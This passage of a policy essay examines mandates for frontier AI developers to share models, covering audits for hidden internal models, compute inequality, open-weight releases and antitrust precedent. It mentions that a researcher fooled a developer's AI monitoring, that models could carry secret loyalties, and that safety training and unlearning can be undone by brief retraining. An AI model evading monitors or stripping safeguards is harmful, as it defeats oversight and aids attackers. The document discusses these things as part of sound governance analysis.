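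Records help only if they are complete. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as privileged employees, so that they could check what each part of a data centre was doing. They could read the code that starts training runs and ask an engineer which model she had used that morning. The group thinks that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its computing power, if the penalties for lying were harsh.

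Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden model when many employees know about it. If 200 employees knew and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 98%. With five employees, it would be under 10%. Employees' decisions wouldn't be fully independent, though, because employees influence one another and stock worth millions gives them a shared reason to keep quiet. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about such a model.

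### METR's access to internal models

The closest precedent is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each also shared private information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents might start running without human permission, but a check for undeclared models would need much of the same access.

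The pilot assessed companies over a period, not one model at its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment. It also suits a sharing mandate because it covers models that a company never releases. Employee-level access is possible too when a company agrees to it. Separately from the pilot, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and managed to disable or fool its existing monitoring systems with modest effort.

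METR relied largely on the companies' word that it had seen their best models. The companies chose which models to hand over, and METR describes no search of training records or data centres for others. Any company could have left the pilot without the public learning of it. Companies could also redact private information, and METR reported a redaction only if it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

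A law could prevent silent exits and let auditors decide what to inspect, but it could not keep their findings current. An inspection of Anthropic that ended on February 23 would have been out of date the next day, when its staff began using Mythos Preview widely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. It recommends the second level, at which auditors see more private information and examine more of the organisation, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Whether a developer has shared its best model is largely a question about deception, so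 a regulator that wanted certainty would need an audit that nobody can currently perform.

### Checking for equal service

Parity is easier to measure, because an auditor can send the same requests through a staff account and a customer account. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a similar audit for competition law. They worry that an AI company could favour its own products by giving customers whose products depend on its models slower or less reliable service without lowering the price.

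Besanson and Celani's proposed audit would record response times, errors and denied requests over a rolling seven-day period. It would cover the slowest responses as well as the typical ones, since an average can hide occasional long delays. For example, if 95% of insiders' requests finished within 10 seconds and 95% of outsiders' within 12 seconds, the difference would be 20%. They suggest flagging lasting differences above 15% unless the company has documented an objective reason.

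Auditors have to compare requests from the same region, under the same system load and at the same service tier. A company's own product may be faster simply because it runs in the same building as the model. Small differences in rare events also take many requests to detect. If insiders had 2% of their requests denied and outsiders 2.3%, the relative difference would just reach 15%. By the formula for capability tests, auditors would need about 37,000 requests from each side to detect it. An automated audit could send that many short requests in a week.

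Besanson and Celani would apply these duties only to companies that others depend on heavily, and they compare what outside customers get with what the company's own products get. A sharing mandate would also need to compare what customers get with what the company's researchers get. Context length and tools are simple to check. For example, a tester can check context length by putting a fact at the start of a very long document and asking the model about it at the end.

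Refusals are harder to judge, because the public version is supposed to refuse some requests that the internal one accepts. The law would have to list the kinds of request on which the two may differ, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and auditors could then look for refusals outside the list. They should count a request as refused if the service passes it to an older model. They would also need to grade a sample of the answers, because a model that gives deliberately poor answers would not be counted as refusing.

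Auditors' accounts should look like ordinary customers' accounts, or the company could recognise them and give them better service. Auditors' requests would be hardest to recognise if they were borrowed from real customers, with their permission.

### What a certificate could show

A regulator could combine these checks into a certificate that covers a fixed period.

| | What auditors could certify | What would remain possible |
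|---|---|---|
| Identity | A random sample of customers' answers came from the registered model | Rare substitutions, or a weakness in a subject nobody tested |
| Completeness | Auditors matched nearly all computing time to known jobs, and nobody they interviewed knew of a better model | A retrained version known to a few people, or a model on machines the auditors never saw |
| Parity | Speed, tools, context length and refusals stayed within the permitted differences | Worse service outside the sampled places and times |

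A developer could register fingerprints and open its computing records within months if a law required it. Attested machines would probably take the two or three years that Ansari estimates, and auditors could rerun sampled answers in the meantime.

The certificate should state how much computing time the auditors could not explain, since a legislature learns more from "97% accounted for" than from "compliant". It should also lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once a key assumption fails. Under a sharing mandate, the developer would need a new check whenever its staff started using a new model or it retrained the public one.

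Such a certificate would make large-scale cheating difficult, because hiding a new frontier model from the accountants, the engineers and the cloud provider would take a big conspiracy. It would offer much less protection against an executive with five loyal colleagues and a few hundred chips. It also wouldn't show whether recipients could afford to run the model as much as its developer does.

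## Why equal access leaves power unequal when computing power differs

Anyone with access to a trained model can run as many copies of it as their computing power allows. A developer might run a million copies of its best model at once, while a legislature with access to the same model can pay for only a thousand. Computing power also determines how fast each copy works and how long it can reason before it answers. Even if mandated sharing gave both sides the same model, the developer could still do far more work with it.

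### What extra computing power buys

A simple formula shows how much the difference matters:

output = A × C^a

Here A is the quality of the model, C is the inference compute, and a measures how much more work extra compute produces. If two actors have the same model, A cancels out and only the difference in compute remains. An actor with 1,000 times as much compute gets 1,000 times as much done if a is 1, about 32 times as much if a is 0.5, and about 6 times as much if a is 0.25.

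The exponent *a* depends on the task. It is close to 1 when the work splits into separate pieces, such as reading a million emails or scanning 10,000 programs for flaws. It is plausibly around 0.5 for research, where copies often try the same idea or wait for one another's results. For a single hard question, such as how to win a close election, it may be nearer 0.25, because the best ideas tend to come early. It is near zero when a job has to wait for a court date or a drug trial.

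The available measurements don't give an exponent, so these values are guesses. The measurements do show that extra compute can make up for a weaker model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A small Qwen model, given a new method for using extra compute, did about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Benchmarks mostly have checkable answers, so the returns to extra compute may be lower on open-ended work.

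In the formula, an actor whose rival has a model twice as good needs 2 times the rival's compute to match it if a is 1, 4 times if a is 0.5, and 16 times if a is 0.25. Access to the best model is therefore worth most where returns to compute are low. Where returns are high, an actor with a huge number of chips can make up for having only last year's model, and an actor with few chips gains less from getting this year's.

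Returns to compute may also be rising. Goemans and colleagues note that extra reasoning did little for earlier models, but that newer training methods made it much more useful. If future models can reason coherently for longer, or can reliably check their own work, unequal compute will matter more than it does now.

However, no single value of *a* holds at every scale. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. A thousand attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63%, more than 600 times the chance from a single attempt. A million attempts raise it to nearly 100%, only about 1.6 times the chance from a thousand. Someone with enough compute for a thousand attempts therefore has most of the possible benefit, far more than someone with enough for only one.

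Actors with the same model and chips can still differ in power. A government could combine the model with classified data or a private range for practising cyberattacks, neither of which an opposition party would have. Goemans and colleagues call the benefit of adding such resources "asset gain", and cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as using 1,000 times the training compute would have.

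### Who has the computing power

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a joint middle-power model, gives the most quoted national shares of the world's AI computing power: about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The first two figures match May 2025 Epoch AI data on large groups of chips.

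That data evidently covered only part of the world's chips. The blueprint's figure for the whole United States in October 2025 is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s two months later.

Newer figures from customs records are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is hard to measure because of smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

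Among companies, the differences are smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind might have had the most.

The formula uses these figures to estimate roughly how much output differs between actors with the same model. The last row compares Anthropic with a hypothetical legislative office that has $40 million a year to spend on AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

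| Who has more and who has less | Difference in compute | Difference in output if a = 0.5 | If a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| The United States and China | 7-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic and the legislative office | 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 6-fold |

The leading developers already have similar numbers of chips, so sharing models among them would bring them close to equality. A legislature, court or newspaper given the same models would have far fewer chips, and would remain far behind the developer on any task where running more copies helps.

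Developers also keep much of their computing power for themselves. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research and training. A developer could switch many of its research and training chips to running copies of a finished model, so in an emergency it could run far more copies than it normally does.

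The leading companies' share of the world's chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the top five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% between them. If the two companies started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip production or investment may not keep up.

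OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A cloud company that learned of an abuse could switch off the machines. This check on exclusive control needs no sharing law, but it may not be strong, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. It may also weaken, because Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres to depend less on these companies, which are also its competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

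### Why cheaper AI doesn't close the gap

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. An office with a thousandth of a developer's budget could afford the developer's present workload in about 2.7 years.

The rate varies by task. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to as much as 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at some performance levels. But the general direction is clear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

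Falling costs help most with tasks that take a fixed amount of work. If a legislature wants AI to read every contract the government signs, it only has to afford enough computing power to do that, even if the executive could read the contracts a thousand times over. In a contest, each side's computing power matters relative to the other's, and the developer's costs fall too. If both sides can run 13 times as many copies for the same money, the 1,000-fold difference between them remains.

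The newest models may even become harder to afford. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that scarce chips will push up the price of frontier access while ordinary users move to smaller, cheaper models. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% since the start of the year. At the usual pace, the best models would gain another 38 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 2.7 years the legislative office needs to catch up with today's workload.

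### Whether defence needs as much compute as attack

A defender can sometimes protect a program with far less compute than an attacker has. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and each scan by a model has a 1% chance of finding any given one. If the defender runs 100 scans and fixes every flaw found, about 37 remain, and an attacker who runs 1,000 scans would find nearly all of them. If the defender runs 1,000 scans instead, practically no flaws remain, and an attacker could run a million scans and find nothing.

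The defender in this example needs only enough compute to finish the job, even if the attacker has more. Defenders can also pool their efforts, because one patch to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. The example assumes that the defender goes first, that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that somebody fixes them promptly. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws shows how badly the last assumption can fail, and more scanning would have made that backlog longer.

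Some kinds of oversight also take little computing power. An auditor needs only a few hundred random answers to check for a substituted model, however many chips the developer owns. Searching a model for a secret loyalty is harder, because the auditor may have to try a vast number of situations before finding one that triggers it.

The weaker side has no such advantage in persuasion or litigation. If a company's AI produces 100,000 pages of legal filings, the other side's AI has to read them all, and the compute required grows in proportion to the number of pages. Political campaigns have no equivalent of a finished patch, since a rival with more compute can always test another message. The side with fewer chips is also at a disadvantage in AI research, which requires chips for experiments as well as for running copies of the model.

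### Sharing the chips as well

A sharing mandate could include some computing power. But the existing examples either provide little compared with what a leading developer has, or are commercial deals that nobody designed as a check on power.

| Remedy | Existing example or proposal | Size against a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing facility | JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips | About 1.4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, counting each chip as one H100 |
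| Reserved capacity | Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 17% of the same fleet, at a commercial price |
| Compute grants | Project Glasswing's offer of up to $100 million in free use | Less than a day of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Limit on the developer's own use | The proposed outside-inference minimum of 70% | More than double the share that Anthropic gave customers in early 2026 |

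Frontier-scale public facilities would be very expensive. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so building the same capacity would have cost about $72 billion. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and Abecassis and colleagues value its commitments to these and other public facilities at more than €20 billion. That would buy roughly half a gigawatt, while OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

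A fixed number of chips also quickly becomes a weaker check. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued, a facility with 1.4% of OpenAI's capacity would have under 0.1% two years later unless the government kept adding chips.

Reserving a percentage of the developer's own fleet avoids this problem. Two percent of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been about 23,800 H100-equivalents, almost the same as JUPITER, and the reserve would have grown with the company. But if 20 legislatures, courts, auditors and opposition parties divided it equally, each would have a thousandth of the fleet, and the 1,000-fold difference would return. They would do better to pool the reserve for large jobs. A single body using all of it would face a 49-fold difference, or 7-fold in output if a is 0.5. Proposals to share computing power with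 poorer countries have the same problem, with many more recipients.

The price of access matters nearly as much as the amount. Forlini reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and a compute bill of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If less than a third of that bill went to serving customers, as it did over the full half-year, customers paid at least six times the cost of the computing power they used. Access at cost would therefore let a public body run about six times as many copies of a model on the same budget. The developer would lose income that pays for research and staff, but the loss would be small if only 2% of its capacity were provided at cost.

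Recipients would also need the right to use their share in bursts. A thousand copies can finish in an hour what would take one copy about six weeks, and a legislature facing an emergency decree may have only an hour. A monthly allowance that it could use in one afternoon would be much more useful to it than the same amount spread evenly over the month, but the developer would have to keep chips free or interrupt paying customers.

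Grants such as Glasswing's are quick to set up and suit defensive work with a clear end. But they are a poor check on the company that gives them, because it chooses the recipients and can stop at any time. A public agency could instead buy the computing power and distribute it, ideally with the legislature controlling some of the money.

Limiting how much of its own computing power a developer can use would do little for small recipients. If a company cut its own use from two thirds of its chips to 30%, a 1,000-fold advantage in computing power would shrink to about 450-fold. If output grows with the square root of computing power, the company's advantage in output would fall from 32-fold to 21-fold. The freed chips would go to whoever paid most for them. Such a limit would matter much more among rivals of similar size, where halving one company's research computing could reverse the lead.

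A public data centre needs model weights as well as chips. It can't run Fable or Astra unless the developer puts a copy of the weights there, which creates another place they could be stolen from. Without that copy, it can run only models whose weights are already available to download.

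## Releasing model weights openly to prevent monopoly

If developers published the weights of their best models, a public data centre could run those models without anyone's permission. A company that hosts a model can close an account, raise the price or change the model overnight. Once a court or newspaper has downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw that copy, charge more for it or change it. The court can use the same model for ten years and check the file's cryptographic hash to make sure nobody has altered it.

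This protection has limits. A developer could build in a secret loyalty before release, and it can restrict use through a licence. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under restrictive terms in the summer of 2026, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The download page for its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also lists a custom licence. Such terms matter to a cloud company that wants to sell the model but hardly to a criminal. A released copy also doesn't improve by itself, so at the usual pace of progress it falls another 14 points behind the best models each year.

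### From Howard's essay to the positions of 2026

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) made a political case for releasing model weights openly, arguing against plans to license the developers of powerful models. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore, he argued, keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, while people inside the company still have the full version. Howard warned that if AI became powerful enough to justify such rules, everyone who wanted power would try to steal the weights, bribe someone for them or get a job with access to them, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Three years later, he proposed barring the leading developer from using its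 own best model for research.

He preferred to regulate risky uses and to protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He expected most people to use open models to create and protect, while experts in security and biological weapons worked on defences for everyone else.

His point about restricted services has held up well, since Anthropic's approved partners can use Mythos for work that Fable refuses. His claim that nobody can enforce limits on computing power looks weaker. He pointed to volunteers who could pool their gaming chips over the internet, but the strongest models still come from companies with enormous data centres.

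Seger and colleagues agreed two months later that openness spreads control over AI, and that it had done more good than harm so far. They doubted that the lessons of open-source software would carry over, because programmers can usually fix a reported flaw in a program, whereas a flaw in a model may take long research to understand and may have no simple fix. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open at first, though better defences might later make them safe to release. They recommended staged release, deeper access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of developers' decisions in the meantime.

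By 2026 some developers of open models had moved towards this view. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open models public goods, but accepts that release is irreversible and favours the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more combative, comparing today's AI companies to the one that once tried to "own the front door to the web". It also reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

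### Prices, scrutiny and political power

Advocates often treat lower prices, outside scrutiny and protection from political domination as one benefit. The evidence is strongest for lower prices. According to Mozilla, on September 1, 2026, the top open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 60% of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a fear among investors that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading companies' profit margins. Cheap AI helps a legislature with a small budget, but one company can still have a far stronger model than anyone else even when prices are low.

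Open weights also help outside researchers, who can examine a model's inner workings and retrain it without the developer's permission. However, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla looked at included the full recipe for the training data, which auditors may need to find a hidden loyalty. Inspecting a published model also reveals little about a better one that the developer has kept private.

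Preventing domination is much harder, because a court or an opposition party would need a model close to the best one in the skills that matter, and enough chips to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so at one byte each, a single copy would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index, in data up to October 2025. For models released since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The increase may mean little, because Epoch AI revised many models' scores between the two calculations.

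In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. These figures come from 17 benchmarks and measure how long after the first closed model an open model reached the same score. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers of open models trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Part of the difference could also be an error, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which sometimes run them badly.

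Some people expected open models to have caught up with closed ones by now. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend on one index until the lag reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the result too seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

On the predicted day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on another Artificial Analysis index, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached Kimi's score on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an agency unwilling to run a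 Chinese model has to accept a lag almost twice as long.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had also overtaken a leading American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis's main index.

These comparisons all use closed models on public sale, but a developer's own staff may have something better. Suppose Anthropic's staff had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for 105 days before its launch, the same head start they had with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have been 169 days behind them when its weights came out, instead of 64. Mythos Preview was an estimated 4 or 5 points ahead of the best public model. Adding that to the average open model's 8-point lag gives a gap of 12 or 13 points. If companies began keeping their best models to themselves, the published lag could stay at four months, or even shrink,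 while open models fell further behind the best internal ones, which is the gap that matters for exclusive control.

### Forcing a developer to publish

Most companies that publish weights voluntarily are trying to catch up with the leaders. Open release wins them users and puts pressure on the leaders' prices, whereas a leader that released its weights would give away its main product. The company most likely to gain exclusive control is therefore the least likely to release its weights voluntarily. Howard defended the freedom to publish, not a duty to publish. A mandate would require the leader to publish and take away its choice of when to do so.

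| When the developer must publish | How far the open weights would be behind its best internal model | Effect on exclusive control |
|---|---|---|
| At public launch | As far as the product on sale is | Ends it for any model the developer sells, but not for one it keeps |
| 12 months after first internal use | 14 points at the usual pace of progress, 28 at double | Limits it to a year |
| Once a rival has matched the model | Depends on how quickly rivals catch up | None, because it has already ended |

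Publishing the weights at launch would help customers the most, but any cloud company could then sell the same model without having paid for its training. A developer that had just spent $1 billion on a training run might respond by never launching the model. Software companies would also lose the head start that Project Glasswing gave them.

A 12-month delay would protect most of the developer's income, since rivals usually overtake a leading model within a few months. But it would leave a gap of 14 points, slightly wider than the 12 or 13 that voluntary releases may already leave. For now, such a law would mainly protect against Moonshot, Amazon and others no longer publishing their weights. A three-month delay would cut the gap to 3.5 points, but it would have forced Anthropic to publish the weights of Mythos Preview in late May, about two weeks before the company sold Fable 5 to anyone.

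Requiring release only after a rival has matched the capability adds the least danger, because somebody else already has it. It still adds some, since the rival's hosted model may have safeguards that attackers could remove from a published one. Moonshot follows a similar principle voluntarily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's statement that the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As a law, this rule could stop two or three leading companies from keeping a capability among themselves. But it would never bind a developer that nobody could match, which is the monopolist the mandate is meant to stop.

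A better rule would require developers to publish a model's weights after a fixed period or once a rival catches up, whichever comes first. Even then, an American law would give Chinese developers the finished model, so they would no longer need to imitate it through distillation.

### What publication gives attackers

If developers had to publish a model's weights, they would in practice be releasing the model without safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) explains that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after the model was retrained on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled team has to remove the safeguards, because it can then upload the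 altered model for everyone else.

Open release gives every state and criminal group the same weights, so guarding them against leaks no longer serves a purpose. Most amateurs lack the chips and expertise to run the largest models, but a hostile intelligence service has both.

In July 2026, British and American government testers measured how much Kimi K3 might help a criminal. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark that requires a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

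The comparison overstates what the public can do with the American models, because the testers had switched off their safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting attacks, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. On 41 tasks attacking the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20.

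That lag gave defenders some time, but it was already shrinking before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### What Moonshot's filtering removed

Moonshot found that it had unintentionally made the new model much better at hacking. According to Maier, the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in later training. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

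It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
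| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the hacking ability apparently came from general improvement at programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. An attacker could probably also recover some of the lost ability by retraining the model on published attack code. These figures come from Moonshot's own test, but a company that wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to invent an 81% success rate for the filtered model.

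Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps less with everyday uses. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models whose initial training excluded hazardous material resisted later attempts to teach it to them and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Moonshot, by contrast, started from an existing model and filtered only the later stages of training. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt.

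### The November risk framework

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. Under it, developers can publish green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

The classification depends on what the model can do after hostile retraining, who might use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because nobody can supervise a published model, the threshold for concern about any given ability should be lower than for a hosted model. Precautions should also depend on how the model compares with the best closed models. One well behind them needs only light checks, while one ahead of them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

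Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then hosted access widened, and finally the company published the weights.

Comparing each release with what is already available is sensible, but it can let the danger grow slowly. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so Kimi's release may have added little, and the next developer can use Kimi to justify its own release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up and want developers to review the total periodically. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse.

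Advocates of openness reply that withholding weights also harms people. Moonshot argues that open models help people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. The EU's cybersecurity agency would not have lost access to Mythos in June if it had held the weights on its own computers. Howard would address the fear of engineered diseases by securing the machines that print DNA, a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers. These are good arguments for publishing models somewhat behind the frontier, but weaker ones for publishing a new hacking model, because flaws take much longer to repair than to find.

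The framework is hard to combine with a mandate because it applies the most caution to models ahead of all others, which are the ones that could give a developer exclusive control. It also leaves the classification largely to the developer. A company that wanted to keep its best model to itself could say it was too dangerous to publish, and that might be true. A law with a safety exemption would therefore need an outside body to test the model, decide whether the danger was real, and reconsider every few months as defences improved.

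## Legal precedents for forcing a company to share

Courts and governments have forced companies to share what they own before, although a body with the power to make a developer release a model would be new. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered the railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit competing lines on equal terms. Courts and regulators have since required access to telephone networks, software and search data. Governments have also issued compulsory licences, which let others use an invention without its owner's consent, usually for a set fee.

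### The essential facilities test

Competition lawyers call an asset an essential facility when rivals need it and cannot duplicate it. The best-known American test comes from *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1983 decision by a federal appeals court. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers' telephones, and AT&T refused to make the connections. The court required proof of four things:

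1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

A claim over an unreleased frontier model would probably fail because the claimant could not show monopoly control. Courts usually look for monopoly power in a market where customers buy something, and nobody buys a model that only its developer's staff can use. Among models on sale, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best are roughly equal. The claimant would have to argue that a company can monopolise AI research tools without selling any.

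A claimant would also struggle to show that competitors can't duplicate the model. Since GPT-4, no model has led for much more than three months, which fits the claim that AI is not a natural monopoly. If automating AI research let one developer get far ahead, its model might become impossible to duplicate. But the claimant could prove this only after the lead had lasted long enough to be dangerous.

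A company normally hasn't denied access unless a rival has requested it, and a rival can't request access to a model it doesn't know exists. Developers send California's officials summaries of internal use, but these are confidential, so rivals wouldn't learn of the model from them.

Feasibility is the easiest part to prove, because developers already host models for millions of customers. However, serving a rival takes up chips that the developer could use for its own experiments, whereas AT&T could connect one more caller at little cost. The developer could also say it was withholding the model to prevent misuse. This is a good reason to refuse an unknown customer, but a weaker one to refuse Google, which has dangerous models of its own to guard.

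### Why *Trinko* makes an American claim hard

Even a claimant who could prove all four parts would still have to overcome the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A telecommunications law required Verizon to lease parts of its local network to competitors. Trinko, a law firm that bought telephone service from one of these competitors, sued under antitrust law because Verizon was filling competitors' orders late.

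The Court rejected the claim. It said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to adopt or reject it. It also warned that forced sharing may discourage the owner and its rivals from investing, turns judges into planners who set prices and terms, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which can lead to collusion.

*Trinko* left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about ski areas in Aspen. The owner of three of the four areas had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Court inferred that the company was giving up profit to hurt a competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never sold the leased parts of its network to the public. An unreleased model is much more like Verizon's network than like the Aspen lift tickets.

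A developer that stops serving a customer is closer to the exception. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival might buy. Windsurf would still have had to prove that Anthropic was a monopolist, but it could have pointed to an earlier business relationship. Because ending a sale is legally riskier than never starting one, American law gives a developer a small extra reason never to offer its best model.

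### The European conditions

European law is somewhat more favourable to claimants. The older standard comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court said that a dominant company's refusal is unlawful only if:

- it is likely to eliminate all competition from the business asking for access;
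- the owner has no objective justification; and
- access is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

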